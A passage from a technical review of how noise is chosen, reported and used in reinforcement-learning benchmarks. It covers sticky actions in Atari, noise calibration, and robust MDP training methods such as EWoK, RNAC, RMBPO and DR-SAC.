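| Voelcker and colleagues, Gaussian mixture | Action | 0.1 and 0.4 | Offset and standard deviation, in command units | To imitate different levels of randomness |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | Dynamics | α from 0 upwards | Multiplier in the noise formula | Swept |
| Zhu and colleagues | Dynamics (position) | 0.02 and 0.05 | Standard deviation; the largest move is 0.1 | None |
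| Zhu and colleagues | Reward | 0.05 and 0.1 | Standard deviation, in points | None |
| Moghimi and Ku (2025), HalfCheetah | Reward | Fine of 70, with probability 0.1 per step above the speed limit | Points | Copied from earlier work |
| Ou and colleagues (2026) | Action | 0 to 0.20 | Standard deviation, in command units | Swept |
| Ou and colleagues (2026) | Observation | 0 to 0.10 | Standard deviation, after normalisation | Swept |
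| Ou and colleagues (2026) | Dynamics (muscle strength) | Up to ±20%, fixed for each episode | Limits, in per cent | Swept |

Only the Atari row includes an argument for a specific number. The two noise levels are meant to imitate different levels of randomness, but any two numbers would do that. Ou's group chose their kinds of noise to imitate motor errors, sensor errors and differences between bodies, which also doesn't determine how large the noise should be.

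### The argument for 0.25 in Atari games

The Farama Foundation bases its argument on human perception. At 60 frames per second, the average delay of a third of a frame is only about 6 milliseconds, though one change in 16 arrives at least two frames (33 milliseconds) late. Players plausibly don't notice this, and a game that feels the same to a person is probably still the same task.

This makes 0.25 a sensible upper limit, but it doesn't show that so much noise is necessary to expose memorisation. The table gives the chance that every change of action in a memorised sequence takes effect on time.

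| Stickiness | 20 changes | 200 changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 82% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 0.004% |
| 0.25 | 0.3% | Practically zero |

A stickiness of 0.05 would disrupt a long sequence almost every time. But one late button press doesn't always lower the score, so a larger value gives a more reliable test. A reasonable choice is the largest value that people can't feel.

The argument applies only at the speed of a video game. If a researcher uses the same value, 0.25, for a simulated robot that chooses an action every 50 milliseconds, changes of action are delayed by an average of 17 milliseconds, and one in 16 arrives at least 100 milliseconds late. The fact that Atari players couldn't feel a much shorter delay is not evidence that these delays leave the robot's task unchanged.

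### Numbers that do not mean the same thing

Noise scales often look comparable when they aren't. A uniform random number between −h and h has a standard deviation of h/√3, so Voelcker's limits of ±0.2 and ±0.4 correspond to standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.23. In the Gaussian-mixture version, the program shifts the command up or down by x and then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation x, for a total standard deviation of √2 · x, or 0.14 for x = 0.1 and 0.57 for x = 0.4. Both versions label their "large" setting 0.4, but the mixture's standard deviation is about two and a half times as large. The MuZero version's disadvantage appeared with both kinds of noise, so the difference in scale doesn't undermine the main result, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know how much noise it takes for the disadvantage to begin.

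The notation for Gaussian noise causes a larger ambiguity. Statistics textbooks usually write N(0, σ²), where the second number is the variance, but many programming libraries expect the standard deviation there. A paper that reports noise of N(0, 0.005) could therefore mean a standard deviation of 0.005 or of √0.005 ≈ 0.071, which is about 14 times as large. The two readings agree only at 1, and the ratio between them grows as the number gets smaller, so the problem is worst for the small values that robot experiments tend to use. Zhu's group avoided it by writing N(0, σ²) and then stating σ.

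The standard deviation of the noise also has to be judged against the scale of the signal it is added to. Motor commands run from −1 to 1 in most of the MuJoCo tasks but only from −0.4 to 0.4 in Gymnasium's Humanoid, so the same action noise is 2.5 times as large relative to the range in Humanoid. Noise on normalised observations has a different physical size for each sensor. If normalisation divides each reading by its usual spread, a noise scale of 0.1 means 0.05 radians for a joint that typically varies by 0.5 radians, but 0.001 radians for one that varies by 0.01.

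The number of independent disturbances also matters. In Ou and colleagues' strongest muscle test, the program changes each muscle's strength by a separate random amount of up to 20% (standard deviation 11.5%). If ten equally strong muscles pull on a joint, these changes partly cancel, and the standard deviation of their combined strength is only 3.7%. A person who is 20% weaker in every muscle is a much harder case, although a table would list both as "20%".

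### Recipes that change when copied

Published noise settings can contain mistakes, and anyone who copies the settings exactly will copy the mistakes too. The appendix of *λ-models* gives the smaller uniform range as [−0.2, 2], evidently a misprint for [−0.2, 0.2]. Noise drawn from the printed range would add 0.9 on average to each motor command, making the "small" noise far stronger than the "large" noise.

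A more complicated case began with Yang and colleagues, who needed random versions of the MuJoCo tasks for their work on return-conditioned policies. They added Gaussian noise to the actions, with a standard deviation at step t of

(1 − e^(−0.01t)) · sin(t) · σ.

The first factor starts at 0 and grows towards 1, so there is little noise early in an episode. The sine makes the noise rise and fall about every three steps. The noise is near its maximum at step 11 and almost vanishes at step 22, because 22 is very close to 7π. The sine is also negative about half the time, but a standard deviation can't be negative. This is harmless if the program multiplies the formula by a standard Gaussian random number, since that number is equally likely to be positive or negative.

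A later evaluation of the advantage-based alternative to Decision Transformer reused this recipe, with a scale of ω = 0.1. Its printed formula for the noise is

N(0, 1 − e^(−0.01t) · ω · sin(t)).

The brackets around the first factor are missing, so the 1 stands alone and the rest of the formula changes it only slightly. The table shows the size of both formulas at a scale of 0.1.

| Step | Original | Reprinted |
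| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 0.010 | 1.09 |
| 22 | 0.0002 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 1.02 |
| 300 | 0.095 | 1.00 |

The standard deviation of the original noise never exceeds 0.1. The reprinted noise has a standard deviation of about 1 from the first step, whether the second number in N(0, ·) is a variance or a standard deviation. For commands between −1 and 1, noise that large would obscure much of what the policy does.

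The later experiments probably used the smaller noise. On HalfCheetah, the researchers set target returns of 6,000 and 12,000, the same as in the noise-free task, based on the returns in their recordings. A robot whose commands were mostly noise would be very unlikely to have achieved such returns. But anyone who rebuilt the benchmark from the printed formula would get a much harder one.

### Time steps and correlation

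Even noise settings copied exactly can have a different effect if the new task has a different time step. Each action lasts 8 milliseconds in Hopper and Walker, and 50 milliseconds in HalfCheetah and Ant. Yang's noise reaches 63% of its full strength after 100 steps, which take 0.8 seconds in Hopper but 5 seconds in HalfCheetah.

The time step also determines how much the noise averages out. Suppose a program pushes a robot with a random force that has a standard deviation of 0.06 newtons, and draws a new force every 8 milliseconds. One second contains 125 draws, and if they are independent, their average has a standard deviation of

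0.06/√125 ≈ 0.005 newtons.

A constant push of 0.06 newtons averages 0.06, which is 11 times as much. With a time step of 50 milliseconds, there are only 20 draws per second, and the one-second average of the independent forces has a standard deviation of 0.013. To keep that standard deviation the same when the time step changes, the experimenter would have to scale the noise at each step in proportion to 1/√Δt, where Δt is the length of the step, which here means reducing it from 0.06 to 0.024.

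Real disturbances usually lie between these extremes. A gust of wind lasts longer than 8 milliseconds, so the force at one step resembles the force at the next. A simple way to simulate this is

wₜ₊₁ = ρ · wₜ + √(1 − ρ²) · σ · zₜ,

where zₜ is a fresh standard Gaussian number and ρ is the correlation between neighbouring steps. The square root keeps the standard deviation of the force at σ for every value of ρ. For σ = 0.06 and 8-millisecond steps, the average force over one second varies as follows.

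| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the one-second average |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.009 |
| 0.9 | 0.022 |
| 0.99 | 0.050 |
| 1 (constant) | 0.060 |

All five rows would appear in a paper as "Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.06". Readers can tell them apart only if the paper reports the correlation and the control rate (the number of actions per second).

How much this matters depends on the controller. In the one-dimensional error model with a = 0.9, independent noise leads to an error of about 2.3σ. Under a constant disturbance of size σ, the error settles where the controller removes as much at each step as the disturbance adds. This happens at σ/(1 − 0.9) = 10σ, more than four times the error from independent noise. A controller that also accumulated past errors and corrected for them could cancel a constant disturbance but not independent noise,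 so which of two controllers performs better could depend on ρ alone.

The name a paper gives its noise doesn't always match how the noise behaves. Yang and colleagues describe theirs as time-correlated, but in their formula only the standard deviation changes with time. If the program draws a fresh Gaussian number at each step, the direction of one push doesn't help predict the direction of the next, and the pushes average out much as independent noise does.

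### Noise that no policy could overcome

Large noise can lower the best possible score as well as the scores of fragile policies. Zhu's game is simple enough for us to calculate the reduction. Each agent has a position between −1 and 1 and can move by at most 0.1 per step. The agents earn 1 point per step if both are exactly at the centre, and the reward falls to zero when their combined distance from it, √(x₁² + x₂²), reaches 0.13.

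Suppose both agents aim for the exact centre at every step and only the noise moves them away. They earn at most about 0.89 points per step on average with position noise of 0.02, and at most about 0.54 with noise of 0.05. Zhu and colleagues found that their method performed best at both noise levels, and this comparison is fair because all methods faced the same limit. But a drop from 1 to 0.54 would not mean that a policy was fragile, because even perfectly coordinated agents would lose nearly half of their reward at the higher noise level.

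Their reward noise has no such effect. It has a mean of zero, and its total over a 25-step episode has a standard deviation of 0.25 or 0.5 points, out of a possible 25. Any harm it does must come through its effect on learning. Zhu's method still found the best behaviour with every training seed, while the other methods performed worse than before.

In most benchmarks the best possible score under noise is unknown. The score of a policy trained for a long time at the same noise level is a rough substitute, though it is only a lower bound. If a policy trained without noise scores almost as high at that noise level, the noise has exposed little fragility.

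### A calibration procedure

An evaluator who has no established noise scale to follow can choose one in five steps.

1. **Choose a physical source.** This could be a motor error, a gust of wind or an unknown load. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from events that are random in themselves, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Gusts belong to the first kind and should vary within an episode. An unknown load belongs to the second and should stay the same until the episode ends.

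2. **Convert the units.** Suppose a person bumps into a 10-kilogram robot with a force of 20 newtons for a tenth of a second, about once every two seconds. Each bump changes the robot's speed by 0.2 metres per second. With 8-millisecond steps, the force has to last 12 or 13 steps. If it lasted one step, the change would be only 0.016 metres per second. The chance that a bump begins is 0.4% per step here, but it would be 2.5% with 50-millisecond steps.

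3. **Measure the effect on several reference agents.** These should include a replayed action sequence, an ordinary policy trained without noise and a policy trained with noise. If none of them loses anything, the test is too weak to separate methods. If all of them fail completely, it is too strong, or the task may have become impossible.

4. **Fix the scale before comparing methods.** Suppose two methods are equally good and an evaluator tries both at five noise scales. If chance decides each comparison independently, the evaluator's preferred method will win at least one of them 97% of the time. Reporting only that scale would make it look more robust.

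5. **Sweep around the chosen value.** Half and double the scale are a reasonable minimum, together with zero. The zero point must be free of noise. In MSK-Bench, for instance, the headline success rates include the noise that was present in training, so they can't serve as the start of the robustness curves.

A video game may have no physical source for the noise, but the limits of human perception can be used instead, as they were for Atari. Even when there is a physical source, it can be hard to express as a noise scale. Chatterjee and colleagues also ran their planners in a more realistic simulator of a wheeled robot, with a model that ignored friction and inertia. The new planner reached its goal in 95% of runs and the other two in 86%, although all three had succeeded in at least 97% when the model was exact. The new planner also coped best in the noise sweep, but we can't tell from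 these results which value of α corresponds to the errors of the robot model.

The third step asks for several agents because the noise scale depends on the agent used to calibrate it, and a single agent can give a misleading one. In the example of the robot that walks 5 centimetres from a drop, an evaluator might want noise that puts the reference agent past the edge on about 1.5% of steps. If the reference agent has an error factor of 0.9, the right standard deviation is 1 centimetre per step. If the factor is 0.97, errors die out more slowly, and the right standard deviation is 0.56 centimetres. At 0.56 centimetres, the first agent would be past the edge on only 0.005% of steps and would look almost perfectly safe. At 1 centimetre, the second agent would be past the edge on 11% of steps.

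Calibration also becomes circular, as it can with sticky actions, if the reference agent is one of the methods being compared. If an evaluator increases the noise until SAC loses a third of its score, the final table will show that same loss for SAC. A new method that loses less at that setting might still be weak at a different noise level or with a different correlation.

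## Noise that robust training methods require

The evaluations discussed so far use noise to test how well a policy copes with disturbances, but some robust training methods also need noise during training. These methods prepare a policy for the worst case by letting an imaginary adversary alter the transition probabilities. In a deterministic simulator, the most common limit on this adversary prevents it from altering anything. Researchers therefore add noise before training, and the amount of noise helps determine how strong the adversary is.

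### Training against the worst kernel

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard formal model of an RL task. It consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor γ and one transition kernel. A robust MDP replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set 𝒫, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P).

For arbitrary uncertainty sets this problem is computationally intractable. Most methods therefore assume rectangularity, which means that the adversary picks the next-state distribution separately for each state and action. The worst case can then be worked out one step at a time with the robust Bellman equation,

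Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of E_P[V(s′)],

where Q(s, a) is the worst-case value of taking action a in state s, and V(s′) is the worst-case value of the next state. Rectangularity makes the adversary stronger than most real disturbances. A robot with a heavy load carries it in every posture, but a rectangular adversary could make the robot heavy in one posture and light in the next.

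The most common uncertainty set uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P(s′) · log(P(s′)/P₀(s′)).

P₀ is the nominal distribution of the next state, and the set contains every P with KL(P‖P₀) ≤ ε, where ε is the radius. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and infinite if P gives any probability to an outcome that is impossible under P₀. The adversary can therefore make bad outcomes more likely, but only if they are already possible under P₀. The table shows how much it can raise the probability that a robot slips when ε = 0.02.

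| Nominal chance of slipping | Highest chance in the KL set |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 16.5% |
| 1% | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 0 | 0 |

In a deterministic simulator, every outcome but one has a nominal probability of zero. Any other distribution has an infinite KL divergence from the nominal one, so the KL set contains only the nominal kernel, however large ε is. The worst case in the robust Bellman equation is then the nominal kernel itself, and robust training is the same as ordinary training.

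In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem becomes one of finding the best worst path once the radius ε of the uncertainty set reaches log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability. At that radius, the adversary can make the worst possible next state certain. If p_min is 0.1%, this happens at ε = 6.9. In a deterministic simulator, p_min is 1 and the threshold is 0, but the adversary has no effect at any radius because each action in a given state has only one possible next state.

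### How the noise sets the adversary's strength

Suppose an experimenter adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a motor command, and the adversary shifts the mean of that noise by δ. At a noise value w, the logarithm of the ratio between the shifted and the original density is

(2δw − δ²)/(2σ²).

Under the shifted distribution w averages δ, so the KL divergence is δ²/(2σ²). The largest shift within radius ε is therefore

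δ = σ√(2ε).

For ε = 0.02, the adversary can shift the command by 0.2σ. Noise printed as N(0, 0.005) leaves the size of that shift unclear, because 0.005 could be the standard deviation or the variance. The shift is 0.001 in the first case (σ = 0.005) and 0.014 in the second (σ = 0.071). Getting the larger shift with the smaller noise would require ε = 4. Readers therefore need both the radius and the noise scale to know what the policy trained against.

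A constant shift of 0.2σ is small compared with the noise, but it doesn't average out. In the one-dimensional error model with a = 0.9, the noise produces a typical error of 2.3σ, and the shift moves the average error by 0.2σ/(1 − 0.9) = 2σ. On a robot with several motors, the shifts share one budget, so with six motors and equal noise, the adversary can shift all six by only 0.08σ each.

### A penalty on uncertain outcomes

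Checking every distribution in a KL set would be hopeless in a continuous task. Fortunately, the minimum over the set equals a maximum over a single number λ ≥ 0, known as the dual form:

min E_P[V] = max over λ of { −λ · log E₀[exp(−V/λ)] − λε }.

E₀ is the average over the nominal distribution. If only one next state s* is possible, the expression in braces is V(s*) − λε. This is highest at λ = 0, where it equals the ordinary value V(s*).

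For a small radius, the worst-case value is approximately

E₀[V] − √(2ε · Var₀[V]).

Robust training is roughly ordinary training with a penalty that increases with the variance of the next state's value. When λ is large, the first term in the dual form is close to E₀[V] − Var₀[V]/(2λ), and the best λ is then √(Var₀[V]/(2ε)).

If the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, the mean and standard deviation are both 5. With ε = 0.02, the penalty is 1, which leaves a value of 4.0, matching the exact calculation to one decimal place. If the two states are worth 5.0 and 5.1, the penalty is only 0.01. The penalty is zero without noise because the next state's value has no variance. When there is noise, the penalty discourages the policy from entering states where a small motor error would do a lot of harm, such as the edge of a drop. This could also help against other kinds of disturbance.

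### EWoK: choosing among simulated next states

Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, built a method called EWoK on a formula for the worst kernel in a KL set:

P(s′) = P₀(s′) · exp(−(V(s′) − ω)/κ).

States with a value V below the threshold ω become more likely and those above it become less likely, and the effect is stronger when κ is small. At each training step, EWoK simulates N possible next states from the same state and action, picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(−V/κ), and passes it to an ordinary RL algorithm.

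With two candidates and κ = 0.2, the value used for the simulated walker, EWoK picks the worse candidate 73% of the time if their values differ by 0.2. If they differ by 0.002, it does so only 50.25% of the time, which makes it a very weak adversary. If all N candidates are identical, EWoK has no effect. This could happen by accident in a noisy simulator if a program restores the random number generator along with the physics before each simulated step.

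Fixing κ instead of the radius ε makes the adversary depend even more on the noise. If the value changes by g per unit of motor command and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, choosing among many candidates shifts the mean of the noise by gσ²/κ. Halving σ therefore reduces the shift to a quarter of its size, compared with half when the radius is fixed.

The first test of EWoK was Cliff Walking, a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The standard version is deterministic, so the researchers added noise. In their version, the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.9, in the opposite direction with probability 0.02, and to each side with probability 0.04. With their radius of 0.4, the adversary can raise the probability of a sideways step off the cliff from 0.04 to about 0.31. Under the nominal kernel, the best policy is to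 walk along the edge, while under the worst kernel it is to keep away from the edge. EWoK learned a policy close to the cautious one using only samples from the nominal kernel.

The larger tests used Cartpole, where a moving cart balances a pole, and a simulated walker that had to stand, walk or run. On the walker, the researchers added noise to the actions because noise in the state could have created physically impossible positions. At test time, they shifted the mean of this noise by up to 0.3 in either direction. Agents trained with EWoK lost less performance than those trained with SAC or TD3 alone. They also generally did better when the joint damping changed. On the running task, however, they scored lower than the ordinary algorithms in the nominal environment.

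On Cartpole, EWoK also beat domain randomisation, even though domain randomisation varies during training the parameter that will change in the test, and EWoK had no access to the changed parameters. On the walker, using very few candidates limited the gain, but increasing their number, N, did not always help.

### RNAC: a penalty on the gap between two samples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proposed RNAC, which comes in two versions. The double-sampling version simulates two next states from the same state and action, and trains the value estimate towards

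r + γ · [ (V₁ + V₂)/2 − δ · |V₁ − V₂| ].

With their setting of δ = 1/6, the worse of the two sampled states gets two thirds of the weight and the better one gets a third. For small Gaussian noise, the set of kernels behind this formula behaves like a KL ball, although it isn't one. The average penalty is 0.19 times the standard deviation of the next state's value, about the same as in a KL set with ε = 0.018. The penalty is zero if the two samples are identical.

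The added noise in the MuJoCo tasks was uniform between −0.005 and 0.005. If the value changes roughly linearly with a motor command, which ranges from −1 to 1, the average penalty equals the effect of shifting that command by 0.0006. This is a very weak adversary, but the tests were severe. They included raising the stiffness of a hopper's leg joint from 0 to 50 and reducing gravity by up to half. Over 30 training seeds, RNAC scored slightly below PPO in the nominal environment, but its score fell much more slowly as the changes grew.

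The second version needs no noise. It measures the difference between two kernels with an integral probability metric, which is the largest difference between the averages they give to any function in a chosen class. When the value function is linear in a set of features, the worst-case value is the ordinary value minus a multiple of the size of the function's weights. Zhou and colleagues penalised the weights of neural networks in a similar way. Trained in the deterministic simulators, this version also withstood the changes better than PPO. In the nominal environment it matched PPO and sometimes did better, which they attributed to the penalty making the network easier to train.

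They also compared both versions with SAC on the hopper. SAC was about as robust as RNAC to changes in gravity, but it lost performance faster when the leg joint became stiffer.

### RMBPO: an adversarial model

EWoK and double sampling need a simulator that can return to the same state and try again. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024), in *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model*, avoided this requirement by learning a model of the environment. Their method, RMBPO, extends MBPO, which trains a policy on short simulated episodes from such a model. The model predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next state and reward. A second network then alters the prediction to minimise

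KL(altered‖original) + η · (expected return under the altered prediction).

The parameter η controls how pessimistic the second network is. In the ideal case, the altered distribution has the same form as EWoK's, with η in place of 1/κ, so the adversary again depends strongly on the noise.

Herremans and colleagues state that without action noise, "the uncertainty set would not be well-defined". Strictly speaking, a KL uncertainty set around a deterministic kernel is well defined, but it contains only that kernel. The formula for Gaussians does break down, because it divides by the original variance, which would be zero.

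Researchers tested RMBPO under changes in the mass of a pendulum, and in the torso mass and friction of a hopper and a walker. It did better than MBPO in most of these tests, both on average and at the lower end of the confidence interval. Its results often fell between those of ordinary methods and those of an earlier method whose adversary could interfere with the simulator. RMBPO was also more robust when the researchers multiplied the standard deviation of the action noise at test time.

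The hopper's adversarial model differed from the original model in plausible ways. It predicted faster torso rotation, slower thigh and leg rotation, and lower forward speed, all of which make hopping harder or less rewarding. These differences grew with η.

The noise and the number of training runs differed considerably among the three methods.

| | EWoK | RNAC, double sampling | RMBPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
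| Added noise | Gaussian, with standard deviation 0.01 on the cart's position or 0.2 on the walker's actions | Uniform, ±0.005 on actions | Gaussian, N(0, 0.005) on actions; variance 0.2 for the pendulum |
| Reason for adding it | To make the nominal kernel random | Most uncertainty sets make sense only for random kernels | The set would not be well defined |
| Reason for its size | None | Cites earlier work | Cites the RNAC paper |
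| Training seeds | 40 or 20 on Cartpole, 10 or 5 on the walker | 30 | 3 |
| Reported average | Middle half of the results | All results | All results |

The noise changed from one paper to the next. Zhou's group cited Yang and colleagues, whose noise was Gaussian and varied over the episode, but used uniform noise of constant size. Herremans's group cited Zhou's and kept the value 0.005 but made the noise Gaussian. This raised the standard deviation from 0.003 to either 0.005 or 0.071, depending on whether 0.005 is the standard deviation or the variance, and increased the adversary's reach.

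The last row matters because EWoK's average leaves out the worst quarter of the results. Herremans and colleagues avoided this kind of average because, they argued, it can make a method look more robust than it is. However, three seeds give only a rough idea of how often training goes wrong.

### Why a heavier robot usually lies outside the set

A KL set can describe some of these tests. For instance, shifting the mean of EWoK's noise by 0.3 gives a divergence of at most 0.3²/(2 · 0.2²) ≈ 1.1 for each motor affected, and doubling the standard deviation of RMBPO's noise gives at most 0.8 per motor. A policy that was truly optimal for a KL set with a large enough radius would have a guaranteed minimum return under these changes.

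Noise in the motor commands usually can't keep the divergence finite when mass, friction or gravity changes. The hopper has three motors, but its observation consists of 11 numbers, so from any given state this noise can reach only a three-dimensional slice of the possible next states. Changing the robot's mass will usually move the next state off that slice, where the nominal probability is zero, and the divergence is then infinite. Similarly, no motor command can change how fast the hopper's centre of mass falls while it is in the air, so weaker gravity leads to states that no amount of action noise could have produced.

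Sometimes a different motor command can reproduce the effect of the change. If a cart driven by a motor along a frictionless track becomes 20% heavier, a command of 0.6 has the effect that 0.5 had before, a shift of 0.1. The divergence is finite, but with σ = 0.005 it is 0.1²/(2 · 0.005²) = 200. Even with σ = 0.071 it is about 1, which is 50 times a radius of 0.02.

A change in the noise can also fall outside the set. Zhou and colleagues trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to drive to a target with uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 on its steering command, and tested it with noise between 1 and 1.5. These ranges don't overlap, so unless the command is near its limits, every next state in the test has zero probability under the nominal model. RNAC's double-sampling version still reached the target every time. Simply training with action noise succeeded 67.5% of the time, and ordinary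 PPO never succeeded. In a second experiment, the noise-free version of RNAC also succeeded every time, while the next best method succeeded 13% of the time.

The success of these methods under such changes is therefore an empirical finding that the theory does not guarantee. Wang, Gadot and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic perturbations "do not adhere to the KL uncertainty assumptions", and they present the tests as evidence that EWoK works beyond its theoretical motivation. Herremans and colleagues note more generally that the true uncertainty set is often unknown or ill-defined, and that the KL set is a common choice in that situation.

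The ordinary algorithms trained in the same nominal environments as their robust versions, so the added noise alone doesn't explain the gains. The penalty on uncertain outcomes might explain them if it leads to policies with wider safety margins. An evaluator could test this by training at several noise scales, including zero. Without noise, EWoK and the double-sampling version of RNAC should match the ordinary algorithm. If they still did better, some other difference between the programs would have to be the cause.

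### Adversaries that need no added noise

Even if the simulator is deterministic, other ways of limiting the adversary still work. The table shows what each one allows the adversary to do when the nominal kernel leads to a single next state.

| Limit on the adversary | What the adversary can do | Unit of the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence ε | Nothing | None |
| Total variation ρ | Move to any state, with probability ρ | Probability |
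| Wasserstein distance ρ | Move the next state by an average distance ρ | Distance between states |
| Probabilistic action robustness α | Replace the action, with probability α | Probability |
| Noisy action robustness α | Mix its own action into the agent's | Share of the action |

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Around a deterministic kernel, the worst-case value is

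(1 − ρ) · V(s*) + ρ · (lowest value of any state).

The adversary can throw a walking robot to the ground from any position. With ρ = 0.02, the robot has only a 13% chance of completing 100 steps without being thrown, so the policy may become extremely cautious. This uncertainty set is the same as the R-contamination set around a deterministic kernel, which Wang, Gadot and colleagues consider too conservative in practice. Finding the lowest value across all states is also difficult when there are very many of them.

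The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other, so it accounts for how far apart states are. With a radius of 1 centimetre, the adversary can move the robot by 1 centimetre every time, or by 1 metre with a probability of 1%. This seems closer to a physical disturbance, but someone has to decide how many centimetres equal a radian of joint rotation. The adversary may also choose physically impossible states, which state noise can also produce.

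Tessler's group avoided impossible states by giving the adversary access only to the robot's actions. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019), they defined two versions. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. This is like random-action noise, except that the replacement is the most harmful action instead of a random one. In the noisy version, the environment executes

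(1 − α) · a + α · b,

where a is the agent's action and b the adversary's. The first version resembles occasional sudden pushes and the second a constant opposing force.

The strength of this adversary doesn't depend on any added noise. With α = 0.1 and commands between −1 and 1, the noisy version can turn a command of 1 into 0.8. This shift of 0.2 is 200 times the largest shift allowed by a KL set with ε = 0.02 when σ = 0.005.

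Tessler and colleagues proved that the probabilistic version is a special case of a robust MDP and always has a deterministic optimal policy. In the noisy version, the agent may have to randomise its actions to perform optimally. In MuJoCo experiments, both versions produced policies robust to sudden disturbances and changes in mass, and performance improved even without perturbations.

Tessler et al. liken a heavier robot to one with an adversary pushing against it. The two are equivalent only if the robot's own motors could produce that push. Action-robust training therefore removes the need for noise, but its uncertainty set still excludes a hopper in weaker gravity.

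### Randomness from a learned model

Offline RL has no simulator to supply a second next state, and in a continuous task the recorded data almost never contain the same state and action twice. This is a problem for KL methods even if the real environment is random. If a program treats the one recorded outcome as the whole distribution, the dual form returns the value of that outcome, and the adversary has no effect.

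*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to generate samples resembling its training data. For each recorded state and action, the VAE generates several possible next states, and the method applies the dual form to those samples. Another network predicts the best λ for each state and action, so the program doesn't have to search for it every time. This reduced training time to less than 2% of what the exact calculation took, with similar robustness.

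The method, a robust version of SAC, did better than SAC in tests on five tasks:

- With a pendulum whose length had changed by 20%, its performance was 35% better.
- In a lunar landing task with 20% changes in engine power, it averaged a reward of 240, while every other method fell below 180. When the engines lost 30% of their power, its reward was 9.8 times SAC's.
- On HalfCheetah with changed damping, the difference was much smaller, with an average above 6,300 compared with a low of just under 5,950 for SAC.

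If the recordings come from a deterministic simulator, any variation between the generated states is an error of the VAE. A perfect VAE would generate the same state every time and leave the adversary powerless. The adversary's strength therefore depends on how badly the VAE fits, which is hard to justify as a way to set the noise scale. In practice, the results were not very sensitive to the model. Changing the size of the VAE's internal code between 5 and 20 did not reduce robustness on the pendulum. Diffusion models, another type of generator, gave comparable robustness but took at least 4.5 times as long to train.

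Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) proved bounds on the errors of a similar approach when data are limited, in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*. They use a diffusion model to learn the nominal kernel from recordings, and cover Wasserstein, total variation, KL and chi-square sets. The chi-square divergence has the same restriction as KL because it is also infinite for any kernel that allows an outcome the nominal kernel rules out. They note that equal radii in different sets need not describe comparable perturbations, so comparing "radius 0.1" across sets would be meaningless.

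Their guarantees assume that every possible next state has a nominal probability density above some positive minimum. This assumption excludes deterministic simulators, even for the Wasserstein and total variation sets, which would otherwise make sense for such simulators. It also excludes a hopper whose only randomness is action noise, since that noise reaches only a narrow subset of the possible states.

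The sets also differ in how much data the guarantees require. For the Wasserstein, total variation and chi-square sets, the number of recorded transitions has to grow polynomially with the number of samples used to estimate values, to keep errors in the learned kernel from dominating. For the KL set, it has to grow exponentially. A likely reason is that a KL adversary can make rare outcomes many times more frequent, and a learned model is least accurate about outcomes that are rare in its training data. Huang and colleagues report no experiments, so it isn't known whether KL training would need that much data in practice.

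## Comparing methods across noise levels and protocols

Noise lowers most scores, so an evaluator can't choose between two methods from a drop alone. The ranking matters more. In several of the examples so far, it changed because one method depended on determinism more than the other. For example, the Brute's lead over DQN on two Atari games disappeared with sticky actions. If two methods depend on determinism to a similar degree, their ranking is more likely to stay the same.

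### Rainbow and DQN with and without sticky actions

*Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) compared two Atari agents, DQN and Rainbow, with and without sticky actions. Rainbow is DQN with several improvements, and it scored higher than DQN in both conditions. Sticky actions usually lowered both agents' scores, although Rainbow seemed to do better with them on Space Invaders. Both agents choose actions from the current screen and learn from random batches of past experience, so it makes sense that the noise affected them in similar ways.

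Another comparison in the same paper had a different result. Castro and colleagues ran DQN, Rainbow and two other agents, C51 and IQN, first with each agent's originally published settings and then with one common set of defaults. On Space Invaders, the agents' relative performance hardly changed. On Seaquest, C51 led by a large margin with the published settings, and Rainbow was slightly ahead of IQN. With the common defaults, IQN led from early in training.

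The defaults include sticky actions, but they also end a training episode only when the game is over, whereas the published settings ended it at every lost life. For C51 and IQN, three other settings also changed. We therefore can't tell whether the noise caused the new ranking. In a separate test, the rule for ending episodes made a large difference by itself. To isolate the effect of noise, an evaluator has to change only the noise.

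### One agent under several protocols

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, measured how much a whole protocol can affect scores. They retrained Rainbow according to Machado and colleagues' recommendations and compared its scores with the original ones. They also proposed SABER, a benchmark that extends those recommendations by removing the limit on episode length. In the table, 0% is a random player's score and 100% is the human world record.

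| Protocol | Time limit | Median over games | Mean over games | Games above the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Rainbow paper | 30 minutes | 4.20% | 24.10% | 2 |
| Machado and colleagues' rules | 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| Machado and colleagues' rules | 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| SABER | None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

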